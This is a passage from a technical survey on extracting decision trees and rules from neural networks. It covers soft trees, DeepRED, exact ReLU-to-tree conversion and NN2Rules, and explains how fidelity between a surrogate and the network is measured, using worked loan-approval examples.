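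Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity, but the MNIST accuracies put limits on it. The tree and the network can disagree only on images that at least one of them misclassifies, which make up at most 4.0% of the test set. They must disagree on at least 2.45%, the difference between their accuracies. The tree's fidelity was therefore between about 96% and 97.6%.

The nodes of a soft tree are harder to read than those of an ordinary decision tree. The rule "debt is at most 10,000" uses one feature and one limit. A soft node applies a filter to all the inputs, and an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the eight filters along one path contain more than 6,000 weights. With images, a reader can at least view each filter as a picture. In a smaller tree of depth 4, one node near the bottom separates only 3s from 8s, and its filter responds to the two areas where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. The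 first filter for Connect 4 separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. Frosst and Hinton concentrated on spatial data because they could display its filters this way. A lender using a soft tree would have to tell the applicant that four times income minus twice debt was greater than 1, which is manageable with two features but hardly with forty.

Soft trees remain in use. *Soft Decision Tree classifier* (Shamir, 2025) provides a PyTorch version with tools for displaying the nodes. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (Moayyedi and Yang, 2026) uses soft trees to plan bridge repairs so that engineers can inspect and audit the plan, which is difficult when a neural network makes the decisions. But a soft tree is always fully grown, so its number of internal nodes rises exponentially with depth (a tree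 of depth 8 has 255), and Moayyedi and Yang note that this makes it harder to interpret.

To address this, they gradually harden the tree and then prune it. They divide each node's sum by a temperature, the inverse of $\beta$, and lower the temperature during training from 1 to a value such as 0.01. Starting at the low value would make the gradients almost zero. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them to zero. After training, they "freeze" the tree, replacing each soft node with a yes-or-no test and each leaf's probabilities with its most likely class. A node with one remaining weight becomes an ordinary single-feature test, and a node with none is removed. Another program removes paths that no input could follow, such as one requiring $x_1+x_2$ to be both above 5 and below 0. The remaining nodes can still test weighted sums, but usually of fewer features.

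### Neural decision trees inside LIME

A surrogate for a single prediction has to fit only one neighbourhood, so a small soft tree may be enough. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* replaces LIME's linear model with a tree converted into a network. The conversion dates back to work from around 1990, which Li and colleagues describe under the name entropy net. The network's first hidden layer has one unit for each test in the tree, which outputs +1 or −1 depending on the result. The second has one unit for each leaf, which switches on only if every test on the leaf's path has the required result. The output layer then gives that leaf's answer.

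Up to this point the network computes exactly what the tree does. The method then replaces each hard threshold with a smooth curve, $\tanh(\gamma u)$, where $u$ is the distance from the threshold and $\gamma$ sets the steepness. This initially makes the tree's predictions worse, so gradient descent refits the converted tree to the original model's outputs near the case. Because training starts from an ordinary tree, it already has a sensible arrangement of tests to improve.

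The experiments tested explanations of networks with four hidden layers on eight data sets. They measured fidelity by $R^2$, which compares the surrogate's squared errors with those from always predicting the network's average output. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than that constant prediction.

| Data set | Linear surrogate | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
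| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris flowers | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree matched the network better than the ordinary tree did on all eight data sets, and better than the linear surrogate did on all but Ames housing. On wine, digits and forest cover, it still left more than a third of the variation in the network's outputs unexplained.

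Part of the neural tree's lead over LIME's linear surrogate may come from LIME's sampling. GLIME, a variant that also uses a linear surrogate but draws its altered copies of the input differently, scored 0.510 on digits, compared with 0.243 for LIME and 0.577 for the neural tree. GLIME beat the neural tree on breast cancer (0.825) and Ames housing (0.913).

The neural tree's explanations were also less repeatable on some data sets. The experiments reran each method on the same case with new random copies and measured how similar the resulting lists of feature importances were, with 1 meaning that they pointed in exactly the same direction. On digits the neural tree scored 0.816, against 0.961 for the ordinary tree and 0.980 for the linear surrogate. The paper argues that this variation reflects the tree's greater flexibility and may help an analyst find a more faithful explanation. The analyst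 would have to run the method several times and compare the results. Someone who runs it once to tell an applicant why a loan was refused cannot know whether another run would have given different reasons.

### Penalising networks that need long trees

All these methods take the network as it is. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, change the network instead. They start from the observation that training can produce many different networks with similar accuracy, and they look for one that a small tree can copy. Their method, tree regularization, adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

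$$\min_W\ \sum_n \text{loss}\bigl(y_n,\hat y(x_n,W)\bigr)+\lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

Here $W$ stands for all the network's weights, $y_n$ is the right answer for example $n$, and $\hat y$ is the network's answer. To calculate $\Omega$, the method fits an ordinary decision tree to the network's current answers, prunes it, and finds the average number of tests an input passes through. If 60% of the lender's applicants leave the tree after the income test and 40% go on to the debt test, the average path length is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Wu and colleagues chose this measure over the number of nodes because a person following the tree by hand has to work through these tests. A tree with many nodes can still be quick to use if only a few cases need the long paths.

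Gradient descent cannot work on $\Omega$ directly, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the fitted tree unchanged and occasionally produces a different one, so $\Omega$ provides no useful gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights. This estimate is differentiable, so the main network can train on it. The second network's training examples are sets of weights recorded while the main network learns, each paired with the true path length of the tree fitted at that point. One training run yields too few examples, so they add random sets of weights and sets from other runs, and they drop old examples as the main network changes.

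The estimator needs every weight of the main network as its input. Wu and colleagues report that the method works for networks with hundreds of units, which are much smaller than image classifiers like ResNet. Training took less than twice as long as with a standard penalty.

They tested the method on speech recordings and on records of patients with HIV or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and compared it with two standard penalties that keep weights small. They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the sepsis data, when the fitted trees had average path lengths between 2 and 10, the tree penalty gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than the standard penalties. Decision trees trained directly on the data also generally predicted worse at the same path length.

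The fitted trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the outcome. These figures cover only networks trained with the penalty, so they do not show how much the penalty raised fidelity. On an artificial problem, a strong penalty made the trees more consistent. Seven of ten training runs produced trees with the same structure, whereas the trees varied widely under a weak penalty.

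A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it tested measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital was stranger. It predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others who had it. Wu and colleagues took this as a clue that unrecorded factors had affected training. But this tree also had the lowest fidelity, 81%, so its odd rules may not reflect how the network makes predictions.

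Tree regularization changes how a network is trained, so an outside auditor cannot apply it, and it cannot explain a model already in use.

### A separate tree for each region

For some problems, no single small tree can closely match an accurate network, and a strong penalty then makes the network too simple. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) divides the inputs into regions and trains the network so that a small tree can match it in each. The regions should be categories that users already recognise, such as surgical and medical patients, so that a doctor knows which tree applies. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) notes that one region covering all inputs gives a global explanation, and one region per example gives a local one.

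Penalising the sum of all the regions' path lengths worked poorly, because training could reduce the total by giving every patient in an easy region the same answer while leaving a difficult region complicated. Wu and colleagues next penalised only the region with the longest average path. This kept the regions in balance, but training took about nine times as long, probably because two regions alternated as the most complicated. Their final version uses the sparsemax function, which spreads the penalty over the few most complicated regions and ignores the rest. It reached similar results about ten times faster.

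On an artificial problem with five regions, a network without a penalty was right on 83.0% of test points, and the trees that copied it had an average path length of 17.9. The single-tree penalty cut the path length to 6.3 but raised accuracy only to 84.5%. With the regional penalty, accuracy was 93.1% and the path length was 8.2. However, the region boundaries were part of the problem's true structure, so they gave the regional method useful information that was not obvious from the training points alone.

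Fidelity on six real data sets ranged from 87.6% to 91.0%, with an average of 89%. Wu and colleagues wanted the network to agree with the tree on most cases but depart from it on difficult ones, where a more complicated rule predicts better. If the two always agreed, there would be no reason to use the network. A stronger penalty can bring fidelity close to 100%, but it lowers accuracy, and they leave the choice to the user.

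The tree is therefore least informative about difficult cases, where a doctor may most want an explanation. A hospital can at least detect the problem by running both models on each patient and marking the cases where they disagree, about one in nine at the average fidelity.

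## Extracting a tree from the hidden layers

Nearly all the trees described so far were trained on a network's outputs. Anyone with the weights can also record what each hidden unit does and build a tree or a set of rules from that. Researchers call this decompositional extraction, and they call methods such as TREPAN, which use only inputs and outputs, pedagogical. Frosst and Hinton advised against explaining a network through its individual hidden units. For many networks, however, the decompositional approach can produce a tree that matches the network on every input, although that tree is usually far too large to read.

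### Working back from the output

CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto introduced in 2001, handles networks with a single hidden layer. It runs the training data through the network, records the value of every hidden unit, and uses C4.5 to fit a tree that predicts the network's answer from those values. A path through this tree might give the rule "if unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 1 is at most 0.6, then approve".

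Such a rule means nothing to a loan applicant, so CRED fits another tree for each condition, this time predicting from the inputs whether the condition holds. Suppose unit 2 is above 0.5 when income is at least 30,000, and also when income is lower but the applicant owns a home. Suppose unit 1 is at most 0.6 when debt is at most 10,000. CRED substitutes these descriptions into the original rule and obtains two rules about applicants:

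- If income is at least 30,000 and debt is at most 10,000, then approve.
- If income is below 30,000, the applicant owns a home and debt is at most 10,000, then approve.

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended the method to networks with several hidden layers. It starts with a tree that predicts the network's output from the last hidden layer. For each condition in that tree, it fits a new tree based on the layer before, repeating this until it reaches the inputs. It then merges the rules from these trees, again starting from the output.

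If a rule has three conditions and each takes four rules to describe, merging can turn it into 64 rules. Every further layer multiplies the number again. After each merge, DeepRED therefore deletes rules that no input can satisfy, such as one requiring a feature to be both below 0.1 and above 0.2, and drops conditions that a stricter one makes unnecessary.

DeepRED can also remove inputs before it starts, using a technique from an earlier pedagogical method called RxREN. The technique tests how well the network performs without each input, and removes the least useful inputs one by one as long as accuracy stays within a limit the user sets.

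### How DeepRED performed

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five two-class problems. For each problem, they varied the settings for growing trees, the limits for pruning, and the share of training data used, from 10% to 100%. They stopped any run that used more than 10 gigabytes of memory or took longer than 24 hours.

| Problem | Inputs | Units in each hidden layer | Network accuracy | Completed runs |
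|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (1 or another digit) | 784 | 10, 5 | 98.8% | 4 of 21 |
| Capital letters | 16 | 40, 30 | 97.3% | 26 of 36 |
| Artificial problem I | 5 | 10, 5 | 99.4% | 11 of 36 |
| Artificial problem II | 5 | 10, 5 | 99.0% | 23 of 36 |
| XOR | 8 | 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 100% | 12 of 12 |

About 46% of the runs failed, 54 of them for lack of memory and 11 for lack of time. Memory usually ran out during merging. On the digits, no run succeeded without pruning, even though the network had only 15 hidden units.

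For comparison, Zilke and colleagues fitted a C4.5 tree to the network's answers on the training data. Artificial problem I depends on comparisons between features, such as whether one number is larger than another, which single-feature tests express poorly. DeepRED's best rules for this problem had higher fidelity than the C4.5 tree and were much shorter. Artificial problem II is easy to write as a tree, and C4.5 did much better on it. More training data did not reliably help DeepRED. Its fidelity on artificial problem II and the letters often fell as the data increased, and Zilke and colleagues did not find out why.

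The benefit of using hidden units is clearest on the XOR problem, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of the eight yes-or-no inputs are "yes". Changing any one input therefore changes the answer. C4.5 never did better than chance on new cases, while DeepRED reproduced the network's behavior perfectly using 150 of the 256 possible inputs.

It could do so because the network solves the problem in small steps. If a network with four inputs first combines them in pairs, a tree for one pair needs examples of only that pair's four combinations, and four well-chosen examples can cover both pairs at once. However, Zilke and colleagues built the XOR network by hand, and training may not produce such a tidy arrangement.

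Even the perfect copy was hardly an explanation. Its 128 rules had eight conditions each, 1,024 in all, and amounted to a list of every input that gets one of the two answers. A person would say "an odd number of them", but rules of this form cannot express that more briefly than the full list.

Pruning shortened the rules in most experiments, without a consistent loss of fidelity. But on the digits, the looser of the two limits removed too many inputs, and fidelity fell sharply. Another option is to change the network itself, as in Wu and colleagues' tree regularization. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz retrain a finished network to make its rules easier to extract.

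### Converting a ReLU network exactly

DeepRED's trees are fitted to examples and usually only approximate the hidden units. Exact conversion takes the tests directly from the weights. It works for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its sum if the sum is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off").

For a network with one hidden layer, the output score is

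$$s(\mathbf{x})=c+\sum_i a_i\,v_i\,(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_i)$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and bias of hidden unit $i$, $v_i$ is the weight from that unit to the output, $c$ is the output's bias, and $a_i$ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Once every $a_i$ is known, only a weighted sum of the inputs remains. A tree can therefore test each unit in turn and hold the appropriate sum in each leaf.

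Suppose a lender's network has two inputs, income and debt, both scaled from 0 to 1, and two hidden units:

$$h_1=\max(0,\ 2\,\text{income}-\text{debt}-0.5)$$

$$h_2=\max(0,\ \text{income}+\text{debt}-1)$$

The score is $h_1-2h_2-0.3$, and the network approves the loan if the score is positive. There are four on/off patterns:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −0.3 | refuse |
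| off | on | 1.7 − 2 × income − 2 × debt | refuse, because income + debt is above 1 |
| on | off | 2 × income − debt − 0.8 | approve if 2 × income − debt is above 0.8 |
| on | on | 1.2 − 3 × debt | approve if debt is below 0.4 |

The network refuses every applicant for whom unit 1 is off, so the tree needs no further test on that branch:

```
Is 2 × income − debt above 0.5?
├── no:   refuse
└── yes:  Is income + debt above 1?
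          ├── no:   Is 2 × income − debt above 0.8?
          │         ├── yes:  approve
          │         └── no:   refuse
          └── yes:  Is debt below 0.4?
                    ├── yes:  approve
                    └── no:   refuse
```

An applicant with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.2 passes the first test with 1.0, fails the second with 0.8 and passes the third with 1.0, so the tree approves the loan. The network's score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which gives the same answer. The tree also shows more clearly than the weights that when both units are on, income cancels out and only debt matters.

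Most of these tests are oblique splits, meaning that they use a weighted sum of several features. In a deeper network, the test for a unit in a later layer depends on which earlier units are on. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, calculate it by multiplying the layers together:

$$\mathbf{D}_i=\mathbf{W}_i\,\mathbf{A}_i\,\mathbf{D}_{i-1}$$

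Here $\mathbf{W}_i$ contains the weights leading out of hidden layer $i$, and $\mathbf{A}_i$ records which units in that layer are on. The matrix $\mathbf{D}_i$ gives the weights that the next layer in effect applies to the original inputs. The calculation starts with the first layer's weights, $\mathbf{D}_0=\mathbf{W}_0$. The matrices include the biases. A network with hidden layers of two and three units needs up to five tests on each path and has 32 conceivable patterns of on and off units.

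### What "neural networks are decision trees" means

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, claims that any neural network, with any activation function, has an exactly equivalent decision tree. (The activation function is the function a unit applies to the sum of its inputs.) He contrasts this with distilling a network into a tree, which only approximates the network. Others had already published similar results for ReLU networks, as he acknowledges, and he extends them to other activation functions and to recurrent networks, which process sequences.

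One of Aytekin's examples is a network with four hidden units that learned to compute $y=x^2$. Each unit switches between two slopes, so the full tree has 16 leaves. Many can't be reached, because earlier tests on a path can settle later ones: if $x$ is below −1.16, it is also below 0.32. After removing such redundant tests, he is left with five leaves, each with its own straight line. The tree shows that the network did not learn that the curve is symmetrical, since the boundaries between leaves are at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1. It also shows that the outermost lines continue without limit, so the network's errors grow for inputs far from zero.

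The claim concerns outputs and does not establish that the tree is small or readable. Both of Aytekin's experiments use networks with four hidden units and at most two inputs. He notes that a first layer with 64 units would give at least 2⁶⁴ branches before any pruning, already too many to handle. With smooth activation functions such as the logistic function, a node would need infinitely many branches. Aytekin concedes that this result may not be useful and suggests replacing the smooth curve with a few straight pieces, but the tree is then equivalent only to the altered network.

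### Counting the regions

An exact tree can have far fewer leaves than there are conceivable patterns, because many patterns never occur. Ten ReLU units in one layer have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conceivable patterns. With two inputs, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane. A new line that crosses $k$ earlier lines adds at most $k+1$ regions. Ten lines therefore divide the plane into at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions, so a tree without impossible branches needs at most 56 leaves to tell the patterns apart.

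For one layer of $n$ units and $d$ inputs, the largest possible number of regions is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n}{k}$$

With two inputs and 64 units, this comes to 2,081 regions, compared with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ conceivable patterns. But the count rises steeply with the number of inputs. A lender's network with ten features and 64 units could have about 184 billion regions. With ten features and ten hidden units, all 1,024 patterns can occur.

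A network can be much smaller than an equivalent tree because it reuses its units, while the tree must repeat the same computations across branches. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee prove that a special kind of network with $M$ units can represent an oblique tree with $2^M$ leaves.

### Why an exact tree may be unreadable

RENTT, an algorithm by Monke and colleagues, avoids most of the regions by building only the branches that real data reach. If a new input has a pattern absent from the training data, RENTT has to add a branch for it. Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with an earlier program for exact conversion on three small classification problems. As the number of hidden units grew, the earlier program's running time rose roughly with the 19th power of that number, and RENTT's with a power between 1.3 and 1.5. They project that RENTT could convert a network with 10,000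 hidden units in about 3 to 30 minutes, but would need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

With this shortcut, a tree has at most one leaf per training example, but it may have nearly that many. Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, trained networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. The first layer alone produced 54,739 different on/off patterns on average, so an exact tree would have almost as many leaves as there were training images.

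A single path would also be too long to follow. The network has 1,000 hidden units and each image has 784 pixels, so a path could contain 1,000 tests with 784 weights each. That is 784,000 weights, more than four times the roughly 169,000 in the whole network. Even a lender's smaller network, with 40 features and 64 hidden units, could need 2,560 weights to explain one loan refusal.

Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretability of such trees "remains theoretical in nature" unless someone simplifies the information in them. They therefore use the exact tree to calculate how much each feature contributes to the output. They also suggest using it to find the smallest change that would alter a decision, or to measure how close a case is to the next region. In these uses, a program calculates the explanation with the help of the tree, so nobody has to read the tree itself.

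### Exact rules for categories

Single-feature rules can match a network exactly if every feature has a limited number of values. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes an algorithm for such networks. The algorithm first divides numerical features, such as income, into bands.

The example network classifies a tomato as ripe or not from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). It has two ReLU units. The first adds 4 for red or 1 for yellow, adds 1 for small or 2 for any other size, then subtracts 5. The result is positive only for a red tomato that is medium or big. The second unit has different weights but is active for the same tomatoes, and the network classifies a tomato as ripe only if at least one unit is active. The network therefore reduces to two rules: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, or red and big.

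For larger networks, NN2Rules works forward from the inputs. For each unit in the first layer, it finds rules, which are combinations of input values that guarantee the unit is on or off. It then combines these rules across the layer. Under each combined rule, the output of every unit is a known weighted sum of the inputs. The sums in the next layer are too, so the algorithm can repeat the search there. NN2Rules always considers the features in the same order, which makes combining rules much faster but may split one simple rule into several longer ones.

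Lal and Mithal applied the algorithm to networks with hidden layers of six and three units. The full list of rules always has a fidelity of 100%. They also compared a shorter list, containing only the rules that applied to at least one training example, with an ordinary tree fitted to the network's outputs.

| Data set | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules in shorter list | Fidelity of shorter list | Fidelity of tree |
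|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% |

It took 12,802 rules to describe when a network with nine hidden units predicts a high income. The shorter lists are still long, and on two of the four data sets they were either barely more faithful than the tree or slightly less faithful.

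Lal and Mithal conclude that users can safely shorten the lists, but their results for the network's mistakes suggest otherwise. On nursery cases that the network got wrong, the shorter list agreed with it 53% of the time and the tree 88%. On adult income, the shorter list agreed with the network's mistakes 98% of the time and the tree 86%. Someone investigating a network's errors may therefore need the full list, which a program can search for the rule that applies to a particular case.

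### Trees that test hidden features

A tree can be much smaller if it tests hidden units instead of inputs, because the hidden layers have already done most of the computation. To understand the tree, the reader then has to find out what those units represent.

Mouton and Davel built a separate tree for each hidden layer of their digit-classification networks. For each image, they recorded which units in the layer were on and which were off. They labelled each resulting on/off code with the digit that most of its images showed, then fitted an ordinary tree to the labelled codes. The table gives averages for three networks with ten hidden layers.

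| Hidden layer | Different codes | Tests in the tree | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.6% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.7% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.9% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.8% |

In the last layer, nine tests were enough, the fewest that can separate ten digits. The tree was about as accurate as the network, which was right around 98% of the time. To show what a test means, Mouton and Davel display the average of all images for which the tested unit is on. In one network, a unit at the top of the tree was on only for 0s. That makes the tree easy to read, but "unit 66 is on, so this is a 0" does not explain how the network recognised a 0. The early layers, where that recognition begins, have the largest trees. Mouton and Davel also note that the trees only approximate the network, since they ignore how strongly each unit responds.

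*TreeView* (Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2016) groups hidden units that respond similarly across the training data into "factors" before building a tree. Within each factor, it clusters the training examples, so that a short list of cluster labels describes each example. It then fits a decision tree to these labels. To connect the factors to the inputs, it trains a random forest for each factor to predict the cluster from the original features.

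They demonstrated the method on small patches of outdoor photographs, each described by 19 features and belonging to one of seven classes. For one correctly classified patch, the first factor ruled out grass, path, sky and window, but it took three more factors to rule out cement. The display also showed which input features mattered most to each factor. For a misclassified window, it showed that the factors could not clearly separate windows from foliage. The network was 96% accurate and the surrogate 94%, so the two agreed on between 90% and 98% of cases. However, a random forest is also hard to read, and a list of its most important features shows only roughly what a factor responds to.

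*Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method* (2020) fits one tree to each hidden unit and uses the outputs of one layer's trees as inputs to the next. Unlike DeepRED, it doesn't merge the layers, which avoids an explosion in the number of rules. But to understand a test near the output, a reader has to trace it back through several layers of trees.

In *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, Seidel and Borghoff (2025) build a tree from individual decisions. They run an input through the network and work backwards from the output, keeping only the units and connections that contribute enough to the result. Each step in the resulting path corresponds to a hidden unit and can expand into a further path for the layer before it. They then combine the paths for a chosen set of inputs into one tree. A prototype does this for networks saved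 in a common file format.

Unlike the exact conversion of a ReLU network, this method does not guarantee that the tree matches the network, although the title calls the resulting models equivalent. The method drops any contribution below a chosen threshold, and small contributions can add up. Twenty contributions of −0.1 outweigh a single one of 1.5, so a path that keeps only the largest would wrongly suggest that the unit was on. The paths also describe only the inputs that the analyst chose. The analyst would therefore have to check how often the tree and the network agree.

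## Measuring fidelity

A tree and a network can agree on the class they predict, the probability they assign to it, or the features that matter most. The same tree can score well on one measure and badly on another, and every score depends on the inputs the analyst tests.

### Matching classes

The commonest measure is the share of test inputs for which both models choose the same class. For a tree $T$, a network $f$ and a set of inputs $S$,

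$$\text{fidelity}(T,f;S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathbb{1}\bigl[T(x)=f(x)\bigr]$$

where the bracketed term counts as 1 if the classes match and 0 if they don't. The result is an estimate. With 1,000 randomly chosen test inputs, a fidelity of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way, and with 30 inputs about 8 points.

This measure can be misleading when one answer is rare. Suppose a lender's network approves 50 of 1,000 applicants. A tree with a single leaf that refuses everyone agrees with the network on the other 950, so its fidelity is 95%. It has no rule for approval, so it cannot explain any of the 50 approvals.

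Now take a real tree that gives these answers:

| | Tree approves | Tree refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Network approves** | 30 | 20 |
| **Network refuses** | 10 | 940 |

Its fidelity is 97%, only two points better than that of the single leaf. The F1 score separates the two more clearly, because it ignores the shared refusals. Treating the network's answers as correct and approval as the positive class,

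$$F_1=\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

where $a$ is the number of cases both models approve, $b$ the number only the tree approves, and $c$ the number only the network approves. The tree scores 60/90 = 0.67 and the single leaf scores 0.

Bastani and colleagues use F1 for two-class problems. In their diabetes data, only 11.8% of patients have the disease. If a model flagged that share of patients, a tree that called everyone low-risk would still agree with it on 88% of all patients. But F1 depends on which class counts as positive. The lender's tree scores 0.98 with refusal as the positive class. Reporting fidelity separately for each of the network's answers is often clearer. This tree matches 60% of the network's approvals and 99% of its refusals.

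### Numerical outputs and probabilities

When the network predicts a number, the simplest measure is the average squared difference between its output and the tree's. This is in squared units of whatever the network predicts, so an error of 2.37 for fuel economy and one of 4.27 for student grades are not comparable. $R^2$ removes the units by dividing by the variation in the network's own outputs:

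$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_{x\in S}\bigl(f(x)-T(x)\bigr)^2}{\sum_{x\in S}\bigl(f(x)-\bar f\bigr)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the network's average output on the test inputs. Statisticians normally calculate $R^2$ against true values, so a paper that reports it for a surrogate has to state whether the surrogate was compared with the true values or with the network's outputs.

The same formula works for probabilities. Suppose four applicants receive these probabilities of approval:

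| Applicant | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.25 |

If both models approve anyone above 0.5, they agree on every decision and the tree's fidelity is 100%. But its $R^2$ is only 0.74, because it gives A and B the same probability although the network's outputs for them are very different. Two models can also give almost equal outputs but make different decisions, as when the network outputs 0.51 and the tree outputs 0.49.

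Other formulas are in use. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, fit a tree with three levels and score its numerical outputs by

$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|f(x_i)-T(x_i)|}{\max\bigl(|f(x_i)|,|T(x_i)|\bigr)}$$

A tree scores 0.9 on a case where it predicts 90 and the network predicts 100, but only 0.33 where it predicts 0.03 and the network predicts 0.01. The second difference may be too small to matter, so this formula suits outputs that stay well away from zero. In *ExplainReduce* (2025), "fidelity" is the average error, so a lower fidelity is better. Readers comparing papers need to check the direction of the score as well as the formula.

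### Agreement at each leaf

An applicant who asks about a refusal sees one path through the tree, and the tree's average fidelity may not apply to that path. The fidelity of a leaf $\ell$ with answer $c_\ell$ is the probability that the network gives the same answer to an input that arrives there:

$$\text{fidelity}(\ell)=\Pr\bigl[f(x)=c_\ell \mid x \text{ reaches } \ell\bigr]$$

This is the figure that *ReasonX* gives for each leaf. The fidelity of the whole tree is the average over its leaves, weighted by the share of inputs that reach each one. Suppose a different lender, which approves a larger share of its applicants, has a tree with these leaves:

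| Leaf | Share of applicants | Fidelity of leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Low income: refuse | 60% | 99% |
| Higher income, low debt: approve | 20% | 97% |
| Higher income, high debt: refuse | 20% | 80% |

The tree's overall fidelity is 0.594 + 0.194 + 0.160 = 0.948, or 94.8%. But the high-debt rule mispredicts the network's decision for one in five of the applicants it covers.

Measuring fidelity at each leaf takes more test data than measuring it for the whole tree. If ten test inputs reach a leaf and the network agrees with it on all ten, the leaf's true fidelity could still be 80%, because a leaf with that fidelity would match the network on all ten inputs about one time in nine. If the analyst can query the network, they can generate more inputs for that leaf, as TREPAN does when it grows a tree.

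### Fidelity on the network's errors

Since a tree's accuracy can differ from the network's by at most their share of disagreements, a tree that agrees on 950 of 1,000 cases with a network that is right on 900 can have an accuracy anywhere from 85% to 95%. With two possible answers, it is 85% if the network is right in every disagreement and 95% if the tree is. (*Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses the same kind of link in the other direction, to limit a network's unknown error rate by means of a simpler surrogate whose error rate is easier to guarantee.)

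The two extreme trees would be useful for different purposes. The one with 85% accuracy is better for studying the network's errors because it repeats all 100 of them, though it adds 50 of its own. The one with 95% accuracy corrects half of the network's errors.

Lal and Mithal measure fidelity separately on the test cases that the network gets wrong. On their car-ratings data, a tree fitted to the network's answers had a fidelity of 95.1% overall but 38.5% on the errors. On the contraception data, fidelity fell only from 93.6% to 90.4%. They argue that a network's errors on new cases come from patterns that are false or hard to learn from the training data, so a tree fitted to the same data is unlikely to pick them up. The car figures are rough, however, because they are consistent with a test set on which the network made just 13 errors, five of which the tree reproduced.

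For problems with two answers, anyone can work out fidelity on errors from three scores that papers often publish. If $a$ is the network's accuracy, $t$ the tree's accuracy and $\varphi$ the tree's fidelity, then

$$\text{fidelity on errors}=1-\frac{t-a+(1-\varphi)}{2(1-a)}$$

The numerator is twice the share of cases that the tree gets right and the network gets wrong. The formula gives 38% for Lal and Mithal's car-ratings tree, in line with their direct measurement. It gives about 58% for Craven and Shavlik's protein-coding trees, whose overall fidelity was 92.4%, and about 40% for their promoter trees. Those trees reproduce the networks' correct answers much better than their mistakes.

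### A close match with poor predictions

For numerical outputs, high fidelity puts a looser limit on how well the surrogate predicts. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate's $R^2$ against the network was 0.9186. Against the true costs, the scores were:

| Model | $R^2$ on true costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the true costs | 0.78 |
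| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate captured 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, but it predicted the true costs less accurately than the ordinary linear model, which the network had outperformed. This can happen because the surrogate's departures from the network can add to the network's own errors. If the network's outputs vary about as much as the true costs, a surrogate this faithful could have an $R^2$ on the true costs as low as about 0.58.

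A linear surrogate could hardly have done better than 0.78, because the other linear model was fitted to the true costs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well a more flexible surrogate, such as a tree, would predict.

### Fidelity depends on the inputs

Every formula above depends on a set of inputs, and a different set can produce a different score for the same two models. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) explicitly specifies the set in its definition of fidelity. It also defines probabilistic fidelity, the probability that the models agree on an input drawn from a stated distribution.

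With such a distribution, an analyst can sometimes guarantee fidelity in advance. Suppose the analyst will choose from a fixed collection of $M$ possible trees. By a classical result in learning theory, if a tree matches the network on at least

$$m=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

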